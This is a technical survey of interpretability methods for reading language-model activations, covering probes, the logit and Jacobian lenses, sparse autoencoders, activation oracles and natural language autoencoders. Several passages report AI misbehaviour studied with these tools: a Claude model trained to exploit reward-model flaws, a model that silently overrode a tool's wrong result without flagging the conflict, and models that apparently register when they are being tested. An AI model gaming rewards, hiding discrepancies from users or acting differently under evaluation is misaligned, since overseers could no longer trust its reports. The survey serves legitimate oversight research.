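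Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a large multilayer probe. On ELMo's first layer, its accuracy was 97.5% for real parts of speech and 91.9% for random labels. The code lengths differed much more, at 96 and 515 kilobits. Another way of computing the code, which counts the probe's weights directly, gave 85 and 470. On the word vectors below that layer, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, 96.3% to 93.7%, yet the real labels had a much shorter code. Code length needs the same baselines as accuracy, though, because average word vectors might also give a short code, so a short code can't show that a probe is reading meaning instead of wording.

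### Probing chat models in 2020 and 2021

Saleh, Deutsch and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding*, tested whether chat models encode what a conversation is about. They chose eight tasks:

- the type of answer a question calls for
- whether one speaker's turn agrees with, contradicts or is unrelated to the other's
- the dialogue act a turn performs, such as requesting a taxi or thanking someone
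- the user's intent across several turns
- the user's intent in a single request
- what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
- the sentiment of a turn
- the topic of the whole conversation

The models were recurrent networks, with and without attention, and transformers. Each had an encoder for the conversation and a decoder for the reply. The small models had about 14 million parameters and were trained only on DailyDialog, a set of about 14,000 training conversations from a website for learners of English. The large ones had about 70 million and were trained on Wikipedia articles before DailyDialog. Saleh and colleagues froze each model and trained a multilayer probe on the encoder's output, which the decoder uses to produce the reply. For comparison, they trained the same probe on averages of the model's own word vectors and, separately, on averages of GloVe vectors, a ready-made set with one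 fixed vector per word.

| Model | Encoder state | Its own word vectors, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 60.7% | 74.7% |
| Small recurrent, with attention | 67.8% | 69.7% |
| Large transformer | 65.0% | 74.3% |
| Large recurrent | 73.6% | 73.8% |
| Large recurrent, with attention | 74.0% | 74.0% |

These figures are averages over the eight tasks. GloVe scored 74.2% with the small models' vocabulary and 74.5% with the large models'. So the small transformer's encoder took word vectors that supported 74.7% accuracy and turned them into representations from which the probe could recover much less information.

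Saleh and colleagues also retrained the models on conversations with shuffled utterances. If a model learns from the order of turns, shuffling should sharply lower the probes' scores on its encoder state. The average score fell by at most about two points, and for the small recurrent model with attention it rose from 67.8% to 67.9%. They concluded that the models had made little use of turn-taking, and that those trained from scratch struggled with basic conversational skills.

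The eight-task average is a crude measure because some of the tasks barely separate the models. On pronouns, every model and baseline did worse than always guessing the more common label. On single-request intents, GloVe reached 98%, which left almost no room for improvement. The large recurrent model with attention did better on the two tasks that depended most on several turns. Its encoder state beat its averaged word vectors by 73.6% to 70.1% on intent across turns and by 63.0% to 55.7% on topic. The topic task used conversations from the same collection as the training data, and Saleh and colleagues take the better scores there as a sign that the models generalised poorly to the other tasks. They also suggest that an encoder may discard information that is useful for the probing task but not for generating a reply. For example, people in DailyDialog sometimes answer a question with another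 question, in which case knowing the type of answer the first question calls for doesn't help much in predicting the reply.

A year later Parthasarathi, Pineau and Chandar (2021), in *Do Encoder Representations of Generative Dialogue Models Encode Sufficient Information*, compared four recurrent designs with a transformer, using linear probes. Many of their tasks came from MultiWOZ, a set of conversations about booking hotels, restaurants and taxis. The transformer's replies overlapped most with the human ones, with a BLEU score of 29.4 against 15.8 for the best recurrent model. Its encoder nevertheless did worse than each of the recurrent ones on most of the MultiWOZ tasks. (The weakest recurrent design was a hierarchical model, whose results on many tasks varied widely between runs.)

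The strangest result is for the current topic of conversation, where the transformer's encoder scored 80.3 before any training. After training it scored about 32, while the best recurrent models reached 89. (These are F1 scores, which account for both missed labels and false alarms and have a maximum of 100.) Parthasarathi and colleagues hypothesise that recurrent networks compress a small dataset into a regular structure, while a transformer spreads it out and keeps the information needed to predict tokens. Training improved the transformer's replies but made the topic harder to read from its encoder, so the probe score can't have been a simple measure of how well the model handled the conversation. The transformer had learned from only about 8,400 conversations, and Parthasarathi and colleagues expected the design to do better with far more data.

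### Reading a situation that the words don't state

In the same year, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) reported a much more positive result from BART and T5, two transformers trained on large amounts of general text. Li, Nye and Andreas set out to decode the state of things that a text describes. One set of texts listed the contents of several beakers and then gave instructions to drain, pour or mix them. A text might say that the second beaker holds two units of red and later that someone drains two units from it, which leaves the beaker empty although no sentence says so. The other set came from a text adventure game with doors, keys and chests.

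The probe judged statements such as "the second beaker has 2 red". Li and colleagues ran each statement through the same encoder and averaged the activations. They then used a linear classifier to compare this average with the average activation over the words that first described the beaker. The probe recovered the complete final state of 75.5% of the beakers from T5, compared with 64.9% from an untrained network and 62.7% from assuming that nothing had changed since the opening description. In the game, the probe was right about 96.9% of objects and pairs of objects, compared with 74.5% for an untrained network and 81.8% for always guessing the most frequent state. It got every fact in a situation right much less often, at 14.3% for the beakers and 53.8% for the game.

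The beaker result is evidence that the activations encode more than wording, because the words of the opening description stay the same whatever happens later. Its activations could reflect the final state only if the encoder combined the description with the instructions that followed. BART's and T5's encoders can do this because they attend in both directions. A chat model attends only to earlier tokens, so a researcher would have to probe tokens later in the text.

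Li and colleagues also tested whether the model used this information, which few probing studies do. They took a text in which one beaker ended up empty and replaced the activations for a second beaker's description with those from a text in which the second beaker was empty. T5's next instruction was then consistent with both beakers being empty 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original sets of activations.

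Most of the effect came from pretraining on general text. Probes reached 74.1% accuracy per beaker on a version of T5 with no further training on the beaker texts, compared with 62.8% on the best model trained only on those texts. This suggests that Saleh's small models mainly lacked varied text to learn from.

### Intent and user attributes in large chat models

Recent work on larger models mostly supports that interpretation, at least for intent. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) probed Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a chat model with roughly 40 times as many parameters as the larger models of 2020. The probe predicted what the user wanted from a message, such as a frank evaluation or recognition. It used only the last token's activation, and both versions of a message ended in the same text, so the wording at that position could not reveal the answer. On phrasings absent from its training data,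 the probe scored well above a word-based baseline and above another with shuffled labels, and its accuracy rose with depth.

The requests for evaluation contained instructions such as "be blunt", so the probe might still have been detecting only that an instruction was present. But it also worked when only the content of the request differed. The same information was present before instruction tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns to follow requests. The dataset had only 120 examples, but the design addresses the main objections to earlier probes. The paper also found that models act on the user's intent less reliably than they represent it.

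The evidence about user attributes is more mixed. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues reported probes that predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg trained classifiers on the text of the same conversations, without any language model, and got 92% to 98%. The models that wrote the conversations were told to reflect each attribute, so the words alone were enough to identify it. As in the invented example, the probes' accuracy doesn't show whether Llama-2-Chat represents the user.

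Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, separated what users say about themselves from what they talk about. They wrote templates in which a simulated user opens by either stating an attribute ("I am a 16-year-old") or giving none, then spends six rounds asking about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. They trained linear probes for Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 (7 to 9 billion parameters) using only the introductions. To get comparable activations, they temporarily added the words "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute.

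The probes reached 100% on the introductions, but this means little because the user had just stated the answer. The later rounds are more informative. With neutral topics, the probes for Llama stayed above 90% through all six rounds, while OLMo's score for age fell to 67%. This drop could mean that the information faded or that the probe no longer fitted activations from later in a conversation. When users had not stated their group but brought up topics stereotypically linked to one, the probes often assigned them to it. They sometimes did so even when the user had stated otherwise, as with a man who asked Gemma about designing clothes.

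Neplenbroek and colleagues checked this without a trained classifier, by measuring the probability each model assigned to the words for the different groups after "I think the gender of this user is". This test also showed the influence of stereotypes. The models therefore seem to carry an estimate of who the user is, though it can be based on clichés.

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trained probes to predict participants' sociodemographics from two collections of real conversations, with no participant in both the training and test data. For nearly all the datasets, the probes beat random and majority guessing in some of the later layers of Gemma and Llama models. This is a much weaker test than comparing the probes with a classifier that uses only the words of the conversation, since people of different ages or backgrounds may ask about different things.

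Researchers seem to have paid less attention to dialogue acts in large chat models, and rerunning Saleh's eight tasks on these models would be more conclusive than comparing different studies. Still, the early findings seem specific to small models trained on a few thousand conversations. The claim that transformers encode context worse than recurrent networks has not held up as a general rule, since the successful results on described situations and intent all come from transformers. The early warning about baselines has held up better, as the user-attribute probes show.

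### What a failed probe shows

A failed probe shows only that one classifier, with a given amount of training data, couldn't read the property from those activations. The model may still represent the property. The information may be at another layer or token, or in a form that a linear probe can't use. Averaging may also have blurred it, as could have happened with Saleh's transformers, where the probe received averages while the decoder could attend to each position separately.

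Sometimes the probing task is too hard. Parthasarathi and colleagues trained a probe to pick out keywords from a user's persona, with 3,754 possible labels and about 10,900 training conversations. All five trained models scored 0.0, which probably reflects the difficulty of the task more than any property of the models.

Some checks can narrow down why a probe does poorly. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tried a multilayer probe where a linear one had done poorly on small models trained on formal puzzles. In one case the linear probe had scored 0.560 and the multilayer probe 0.525, so the restriction to linear probes wasn't the cause of the low score. It also helps to run the same probe on a model or layer where the property is known to be readable, because a failure there would point to the probe or the data.

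If a probe still fails after all these checks, that is reasonable evidence that the property isn't in an easily usable form at the places tested. The information may still be there, since a more complicated classifier might recover it. The model may also represent a related property that the researcher didn't think to label. For example, it might group questions in a way that helps it predict replies, rather than into places, people and numbers, and a probe trained on the researcher's categories wouldn't reveal that grouping.

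## Reading activations without choosing the concept in advance

Unlike probes, several methods need no labelled examples, so they can reveal content the researcher didn't think to look for. The simplest return a ranked list of words for an activation, while others break it into learned features or have a second language model describe it in sentences. The more expressive methods can detect content the simpler ones miss, but they produce more false details.

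### The logit lens

A transformer chooses its next word by multiplying its last activation by the unembedding matrix. The logit lens does the same with an activation h from an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

W_U is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the rescaling step that the model always applies before it. The result is the probability the model would assign to each token in the vocabulary if the remaining layers added nothing.

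*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, applies the logit lens to Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower of the layers shown, the top words are continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The model may have represented a spider much earlier, but in a form that the unembedding can't decode. Later layers change how the model encodes a concept as well as adding new information.

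One correction, the tuned lens, uses a separate linear map for each layer, trained to predict the model's final output. This training makes it good at predicting the answer but less useful for showing how the model reached it. On a prompt where a model had to identify Mars before answering "red", the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the layers onwards and never ranked "Mars" first.

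### Deriving the J-lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which calculates the correction from the model instead of learning it through training. The researchers work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

Suppose someone adds a small change δ to the activation at layer ℓ and position t. The remaining layers pass the change on, so the final activation changes at position t and possibly at every later position t′. If δ is small enough, the effect is nearly linear:

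change in h_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

The expression in brackets is the Jacobian, a square table of numbers. The entry in row i and column j is how much the ith number of the final activation changes per unit change in the jth number of the earlier activation. Software can compute the Jacobian exactly for any prompt, using the same procedure that developers use to calculate weight updates during training.

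Gurnee and colleagues computed Jacobians for a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like the model's pretraining data, and averaged them:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all prompts, all positions t and all t′ ≥ t

They then put the average into the logit lens:

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Each layer needs only one such matrix, which works for every conversation. If J_ℓ left activations unchanged, the formula would reduce to the logit lens. (For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, they stopped one layer short of the end, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.)

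The J-lens also gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. If u is the unembedding vector for "spider", a small change δ raises the score for "spider" by about

u · (J_ℓ δ) = (J_ℓᵀ u) · δ

so v = J_ℓᵀ u is the J-lens direction for "spider". Its strength in an activation is a dot product, like the strength of the France direction in the earlier example. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that v keeps a useful property after the averaging: among all small changes of the same size, the one along v raises the average score for "spider" the most.

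### Why the average matters

A Jacobian from a single prompt combines what a pattern represents with how the model uses it in that prompt. The invented figures below show how much a pattern for spiders might raise the scores of two words in four contexts.

| Context | "spider" | "eight" |
|---|---|---|
| A question about the number of legs | 1 | 6 |
| A description of a cellar | 2 | 0 |
| A request to name an animal | 4 | 0 |
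| A story about a garden | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 1.5 |

In the first context, the pattern seems to represent "eight", the word the model is about to output. Averaged across contexts, it raises the likelihood of "spider" more, because the model could use that word in many situations. With a thousand prompts, any single use of the pattern has even less influence on the average. The average therefore identifies the words that an activation makes the model more likely to output in a suitable context.

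Gurnee and colleagues tested this on six sets of prompts that each required a known intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. On all six sets, the J-lens ranked these concepts higher than the logit lens and the tuned lens did, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. It was also the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. One would expect both results if the lens separates words the model is ready to produce from the word it is about to produce.

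When Sonnet 4.5 processes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" at intermediate layers. *J-Space* repeats the test on Gemma with its own prompt. There, "spiders" appears in the J-lens list at layer 21 and ranks first from layers 22 to 24, well before it appears in the logit lens. When Claude Opus 4.5 is asked for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers, in the order of the calculation.

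The words can be unrelated to the text the model is writing. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about an old painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top J-lens word was "orange" across a range of layers, and in the last few layers it changed to the end of "crookedly".

### The J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so J-lens directions can add up to almost any activation if someone uses enough of them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few. They define the J-space at a layer as the set of all activations of the form

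x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ, with every aᵢ ≥ 0

where the v's are J-lens directions and k is a small number, usually no more than 25. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in this set, and the rest of the activation lies outside it. Despite the name, the J-space is not a separate part of the network.

They chose the limit of 25 by rebuilding activations from J-lens directions, adding more until the next one helped less than random directions did. In the middle layers, this typically happened at around 25 directions. At that point the J-lens directions accounted for at most 10% more of the variance in the activations than the same number of random directions. Most of an activation therefore lies outside the J-space, but experiments that swap or remove J-space content show that this small part strongly affects some kinds of answer.

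### What a list of words leaves out

The J-lens can name a concept only if its name is a single token. In a transcript about blackmail, it gave the fragment "black", and for photosynthesis it gave "phot". To get round this, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude write passages leading up to each of about 12,700 common words. For each word, they averaged the activations just before it and used the average to calculate a direction. This "template lens" gives "blackmail", but it sometimes jumps to the final answer, as the tuned lens does, and researchers have to choose its vocabulary in advance.

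A list also leaves out the relations between its words. "Which teams had France beaten?" and "Which teams had beaten France?" could both produce "France", "teams" and "win", and the list wouldn't show who beat whom.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing to read or the lens fails to read it. Even in later layers, they can't make sense of some lists.

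Finally, a model may represent a property even if the word for it is missing from the J-lens, because it can use a property without being ready to name it. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 for the next word of a passage set in the past, it gave a suitable word, but "past" never appeared in the J-lens. If they instead asked when the events took place, "past" appeared while the model processed the same passage.

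### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder learns its own set of directions, called features, and doesn't need a word for each. It is a small network with an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from the active ones:

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. In a common version, training minimises

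‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, so only a few features out of many thousands are active at once.

The earlier example used the activation (3, 1, 2), with a France direction at a strength of 3.4 and a capital-city direction at a strength of 1.2. An autoencoder with only these two features would rebuild the activation as (3, 0, 2). If the missing 1 represented something else about the question, such as the user's wish for a short answer, the features wouldn't show it.

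The features come without names. Šekrst and Geld (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026) point out that training rewards accurate reconstruction whether or not people can understand the features. After training, a person or a language model reads the texts in which a feature is most active and writes a label for what they have in common. Researchers can test the label by using it to predict where the feature will be active in other texts, but these predictions may be accurate even if the label describes something that merely accompanies the real cause.

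Features can also be missing. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's replies during training. The model had learned about these flaws from documents describing a fictitious Oxford study. An AI agent investigating the model with a sparse autoencoder found features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model flaws that connected them. The autoencoder had not been trained on the documents.

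Sparse autoencoders pick up much that the J-lens can't. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small fraction of their features aligned with the J-space, and that the rest mostly concerned syntax and low-level bookkeeping.

A transcoder uses sparse features to predict the output of a layer's feed-forward part from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the outputs of several later ones. Researchers can substitute the transcoder for the original feed-forward parts and trace which features affect which. When they traced how Claude Haiku 3.5 answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a Texas feature became active before the model answered "Austin". Šekrst and Geld caution that such a trace describes the substitute, which could produce the same outputs as the original through different computations. To test the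 trace against the original model, the researchers also replaced the Texas feature with one for California, and the original model's answer changed to "Sacramento".

### Models that answer questions about activations

*LatentQA* introduced a way to train a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. The training data come from conversations with a known instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, so the researchers can write correct answers to questions like "What is the assistant's tone?" Someone using the method still has to think of a question, but doesn't need to train a new probe for it.

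Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on about a million examples of three kinds of task. Their "oracles" answered questions about instructions, answered yes-or-no questions about texts, and predicted the words just before or after the point where an activation came from. To ask about an activation v, a researcher writes a prompt with a placeholder token and adds v to the oracle's own activation h at that token, early in the network:

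h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, so the oracle can take activations from different layers without further adjustment.

In one test, the target models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internal states. In another, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people and then gave them only a name. The oracles named attributes such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time for the three open models, compared with 5% for untrained oracles, and 35% of the time for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles can therefore recover some information that the text doesn't contain, though they usually got these facts wrong. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that an oracle often answers even when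 it has little evidence.

A correct answer may not reveal much about the target model, either. If an oracle recovers the word "France" from an activation, it can answer "Paris" from its own knowledge, even if the target model had not represented Paris. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a language model given only the input text matched or outperformed methods that read activations on some common tests. Those tests have the same weakness as a probing task that a word-average baseline can solve.

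*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested publicly released oracles on new problems. The oracles' answers were often too vague to check, and when the researchers pushed for specifics, the details were confidently stated but made up. Many apparent successes came from paraphrasing text near the activation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest improvements from training on questions that can't be answered just by reconstructing the text.

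Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, take the opposite approach by letting readers inspect the reconstruction. One model turns the activation back into text, and a separate model answers questions using only that text. This improved recovery of details by up to 9.3 percentage points over the strongest alternative. However, the method is designed to recover the input to the model being studied, which is only part of what an activation might represent.

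### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed the question as well. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both adapted from the target model. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. The pair learns by repeating four steps:

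1. Take an activation h from the target model as it processes some text.
2. Have the verbalizer write a description z.
3. Have the reconstructor turn z into an estimate ĥ, and measure the error ‖h − ĥ‖².
4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

The loss L is the average error over many activations and descriptions. To make it easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained:

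FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

h̄ is the mean activation. If always guessing the mean gave an average error of 0.8 and the reconstructor's average error was 0.2, the FVE would be 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75.

Copies of the target model initially wrote nonsense, so the team first trained them on Claude's summaries of the text before each activation. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models. A penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to its initial style.

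The method has turned up things that nobody had thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message written entirely in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, and before any obvious clue in the message. This led the team to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. With the reward-model example, descriptions sometimes named the fictitious Oxford study, although the autoencoder's training data hadn't included it either. (The verbalizer started as a copy of the model that had learned about the study, which probably helped.)

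### Confabulated details

The descriptions are much more accurate about themes than about specifics. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) includes an example about a performer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, followed by two other wrong names.

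Fraser-Taliente's team released four autoencoders for open models that describe activations in text. Lek and colleagues had a language model check every claim in descriptions from these autoencoders. Between 76% and 93% of the claims had no support in the source text or contradicted it. The descriptions still contained information about the activations, because a model that saw only a description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time.

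The first of these results may exaggerate the problem. An activation can represent something that the text doesn't mention, such as the answer to a question. A claim that the text doesn't support may therefore still describe the activation correctly, but this doesn't explain the wrong names.

More training doesn't seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three open models and found that the rate rose.

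### Why good reconstruction is not enough

A verbalizer could describe every activation about France as "a text about Spain" while the reconstructor learns to turn that phrase into a France activation. Reconstruction would be excellent even though every description was false. Šekrst and Geld point out that reconstruction shows that a text can identify an activation, not that it describes the activation correctly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a version of this in early runs without the initial training on summaries, when the descriptions sometimes became garbled even though the FVE increased.

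Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, looked for this kind of private code in a small artificial setting where he knew exactly what each text contained. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer used false wording that its reconstructor had learned to rely on. A separately trained reconstructor relied on that wording far less, but still relied on the true claims.

He found a different problem in one of the released autoencoders. When he changed specific claims one at a time, reconstruction got detectably worse for only about 2% of them, although it was good overall. That figure is a lower bound, because the test also missed many changes to information that the activation was known to contain. Reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when he masked the content words, so it seems to have depended on the general subject. The verbalizer may therefore receive almost no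 penalty for a wrong name that fits the subject.

The scoring can also fail to reward a correct detail. Lek and colleagues consider four equally likely activations, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A description that says "horizontal" rules out two of them, but the average of the other two is still (0, 0). If the reconstructor has to guess a single activation of length 1, its lowest possible average error is

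2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the remaining candidates. Since μ is zero with or without the description, the error stays at 2 and the verbalizer gets no credit. In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also sees a noisy version of the activation, so it helps to know which candidates to exclude. This limited the growth of confabulation but didn't eliminate it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used several checks of their own:

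- **Rewording:** they paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French and shuffled their parts. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording. It can't rule out a code like "Spain" for France, which would survive translation.
- **Deleting claims:** removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones on average, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims.
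- **Repetition:** claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.
- **Other methods:** sparse autoencoder features generally supported the descriptions. In one case, a tool gave Opus 4.6 the wrong result, 492, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it was relying on its own earlier calculation, and a trace of its features supported this.
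- **Intervention:** they edited a description to replace a planned rhyme, "rabbit", with "mouse", and used the reconstructor to carry the change back into the model.

Even a successful intervention can leave it uncertain what an activation represents. Descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations mentioned being tested more often when the model was being tested, and less often when the team made the prompts more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the method can detect a model's unspoken recognition that it is being tested. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing only how artificial the prompt looks would change in the same way. Separating these explanations would require prompts that look artificial but don't suggest a test, and prompts that suggest a test but don't look artificial.

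Compute requirements also affect which method a researcher can use. The J-lens requires one matrix multiplication per layer, while a natural language autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so using it on every token of a very long conversation is impractical.

| Method | What it can surface | What it misses or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Words close to the model's next output, mostly in later layers | Concepts that earlier layers encode differently |
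| J-lens | Unspoken one-token concepts that the model is ready to name | Longer names, relations between concepts, properties the model uses without being ready to name them, and most content in early layers |
| Sparse autoencoder | Features without a one-word name, including syntax | Concepts absent from its dictionary; labels may describe something that only accompanies the feature |
| Transcoder | Steps by which some features affect others | Any step where the substitute works differently from the original model |
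| LatentQA and activation oracles | Answers to free-form questions, including some facts absent from the text | Anything nobody asks about; answers may come from reconstructed text, the oracle's own knowledge or invention |
| Natural language autoencoder | Themes, relations and unexpected content, in sentences | Reliable names, quotations and other details; content that the verbalizer can't put into words |

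## Finding the layers, positions and units that carry a query's meaning

A researcher can use a probe or a lens to read any of the 600 activations that the France question produces in a 60-layer model, and can try to locate the question's meaning by layer, by token position, or by unit, such as a neuron or a direction. Content is local in one of these respects if it occupies a small part of what is available, and distributed if many parts share it. It can be local in one respect and distributed in another. For example, a model could represent France along a single direction but repeat that direction at dozens of layers and at every position after the word.

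### Layers

Because of how a transformer is designed, the first activation at "France" can represent little except which token it is, and the last has to produce the scores for the next token. We need experiments to find out what the layers in between represent.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* has the most detailed measurements. It applies the J-lens to 25 evenly spaced layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and numbers them by percentage of the model's depth. Several statistics change at about 38% depth and again at about 92%.

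| Statistic | Before about 38% | About 38% to 92% | After about 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the top J-lens words include the model's predicted next token | Almost never | Slowly rising | Rises steeply |
| How strongly a readout favours a few words | Hardly at all | Strongly | Less strongly |
| How often the same word stays on top at nearby tokens | About as often as chance | Much more often than chance | Falls back towards chance |

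Persistence is the most informative of these about meaning. The current and next words change at every token, while a topic can last for paragraphs. If the same word stays at the top of the readout across tokens, the activation probably represents something more abstract than the current or next word.

The boundaries may be less sharp than this suggests. The transitions are more gradual in some models, and sampling only 25 layers makes them look more abrupt than they are. All the statistics also depend on the J-lens, which may fail in the early layers.

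Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran a test that doesn't need the lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of the input vectors for two countries, A and B:

(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

If A is France and B is Japan, α = 0.6 gives an input that is 60% France and 40% Japan, which no real text could produce. They raised α from 0 to 1 for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. At each layer, they measured how far the activation h had moved from its pure-Japan state towards its pure-France state:

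share(α) = (h(α) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖²

The share is 0 for pure Japan and 1 for pure France. In the early layers it rose smoothly with α, so a 60% blend gave a share of roughly 0.6. From about 38% of depth onwards, it stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched sharply between them at some threshold. Even for the most ambiguous blends, the model tended to favour one country or the other in any given sentence. With the J-lens, the names of unambiguous countries appeared after a few layers, but no name appeared for the most ambiguous blends until about 38% of depth. Both methods suggest that something in the model changes at about that depth.

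The middle band holds only a limited amount of J-lens content at once. About 25 word directions are active there, compared with almost none in the first third of the model, but they don't represent 25 separate ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of 80 unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were among the top 25 J-lens words at any given comma, counting a word if it appeared at any layer in the band. At a single layer, only one or two were. When all 80 words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared in the readout within the first few items, including animals the model hadn't reached yet. The model seems to have represented the category by activating its members. When the list then switched to colours, colour words dominated the readout after a single colour.

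A long message with several unrelated requests might therefore exceed what the J-space can hold at its last token, although the model could still attend to earlier tokens or represent the requests outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to "Tell me about" many concepts, recorded the activation just before each reply, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. Typically, only 6% to 7% of the variance of the result lay in the J-space, so the J-lens doesn't capture most of what distinguishes one topic from another.

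Abstract content in Sonnet 4.5 is spread over roughly the middle half of the model's layers, partly because patterns persist in the residual stream. It makes sense to ask at which layer some content first becomes readable, but there may be no single layer that holds it.

### The same meaning in different languages

A model that selects France instead of Japan may be representing only the word "France", not its meaning. Translation can help separate the two, because a French question and its Chinese version share a meaning but no words.

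An early test used Llama-2, a family of models from Meta whose training text was almost 90% English. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave the models four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", to translate. They applied the logit lens at the last token of this prompt. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, no word stood out up to layer 40. The lens favoured the English word, "flower", from layers 41 to 70, and the correct Chinese word, 花, only in the last ten layers.

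It looks as if the model translated French into English and then English into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues were more cautious, because they also measured how closely the activations resembled the vectors for words in any language:

E² = average of cos²(h, u) / average of cos²(u, u′)

Here h is the activation, u and u′ are the unembedding vectors of tokens, and cos is the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length 1. The top average is over all tokens and the bottom one over all pairs of tokens, so a typical token's own vector would have an E of about 100%. For the activations, E was only about 20% up to layer 70, and then rose to 30% as the Chinese word replaced the English one. Most of the activation in the "English" layers therefore had no immediate effect on which word scored highest. They concluded that Llama-2 works with "concepts that are biased toward English" rather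 than English words. The logit lens has to return a word in some language, so it returns "flower" even if a concept's activation is only slightly closer to "flower" than to 花.

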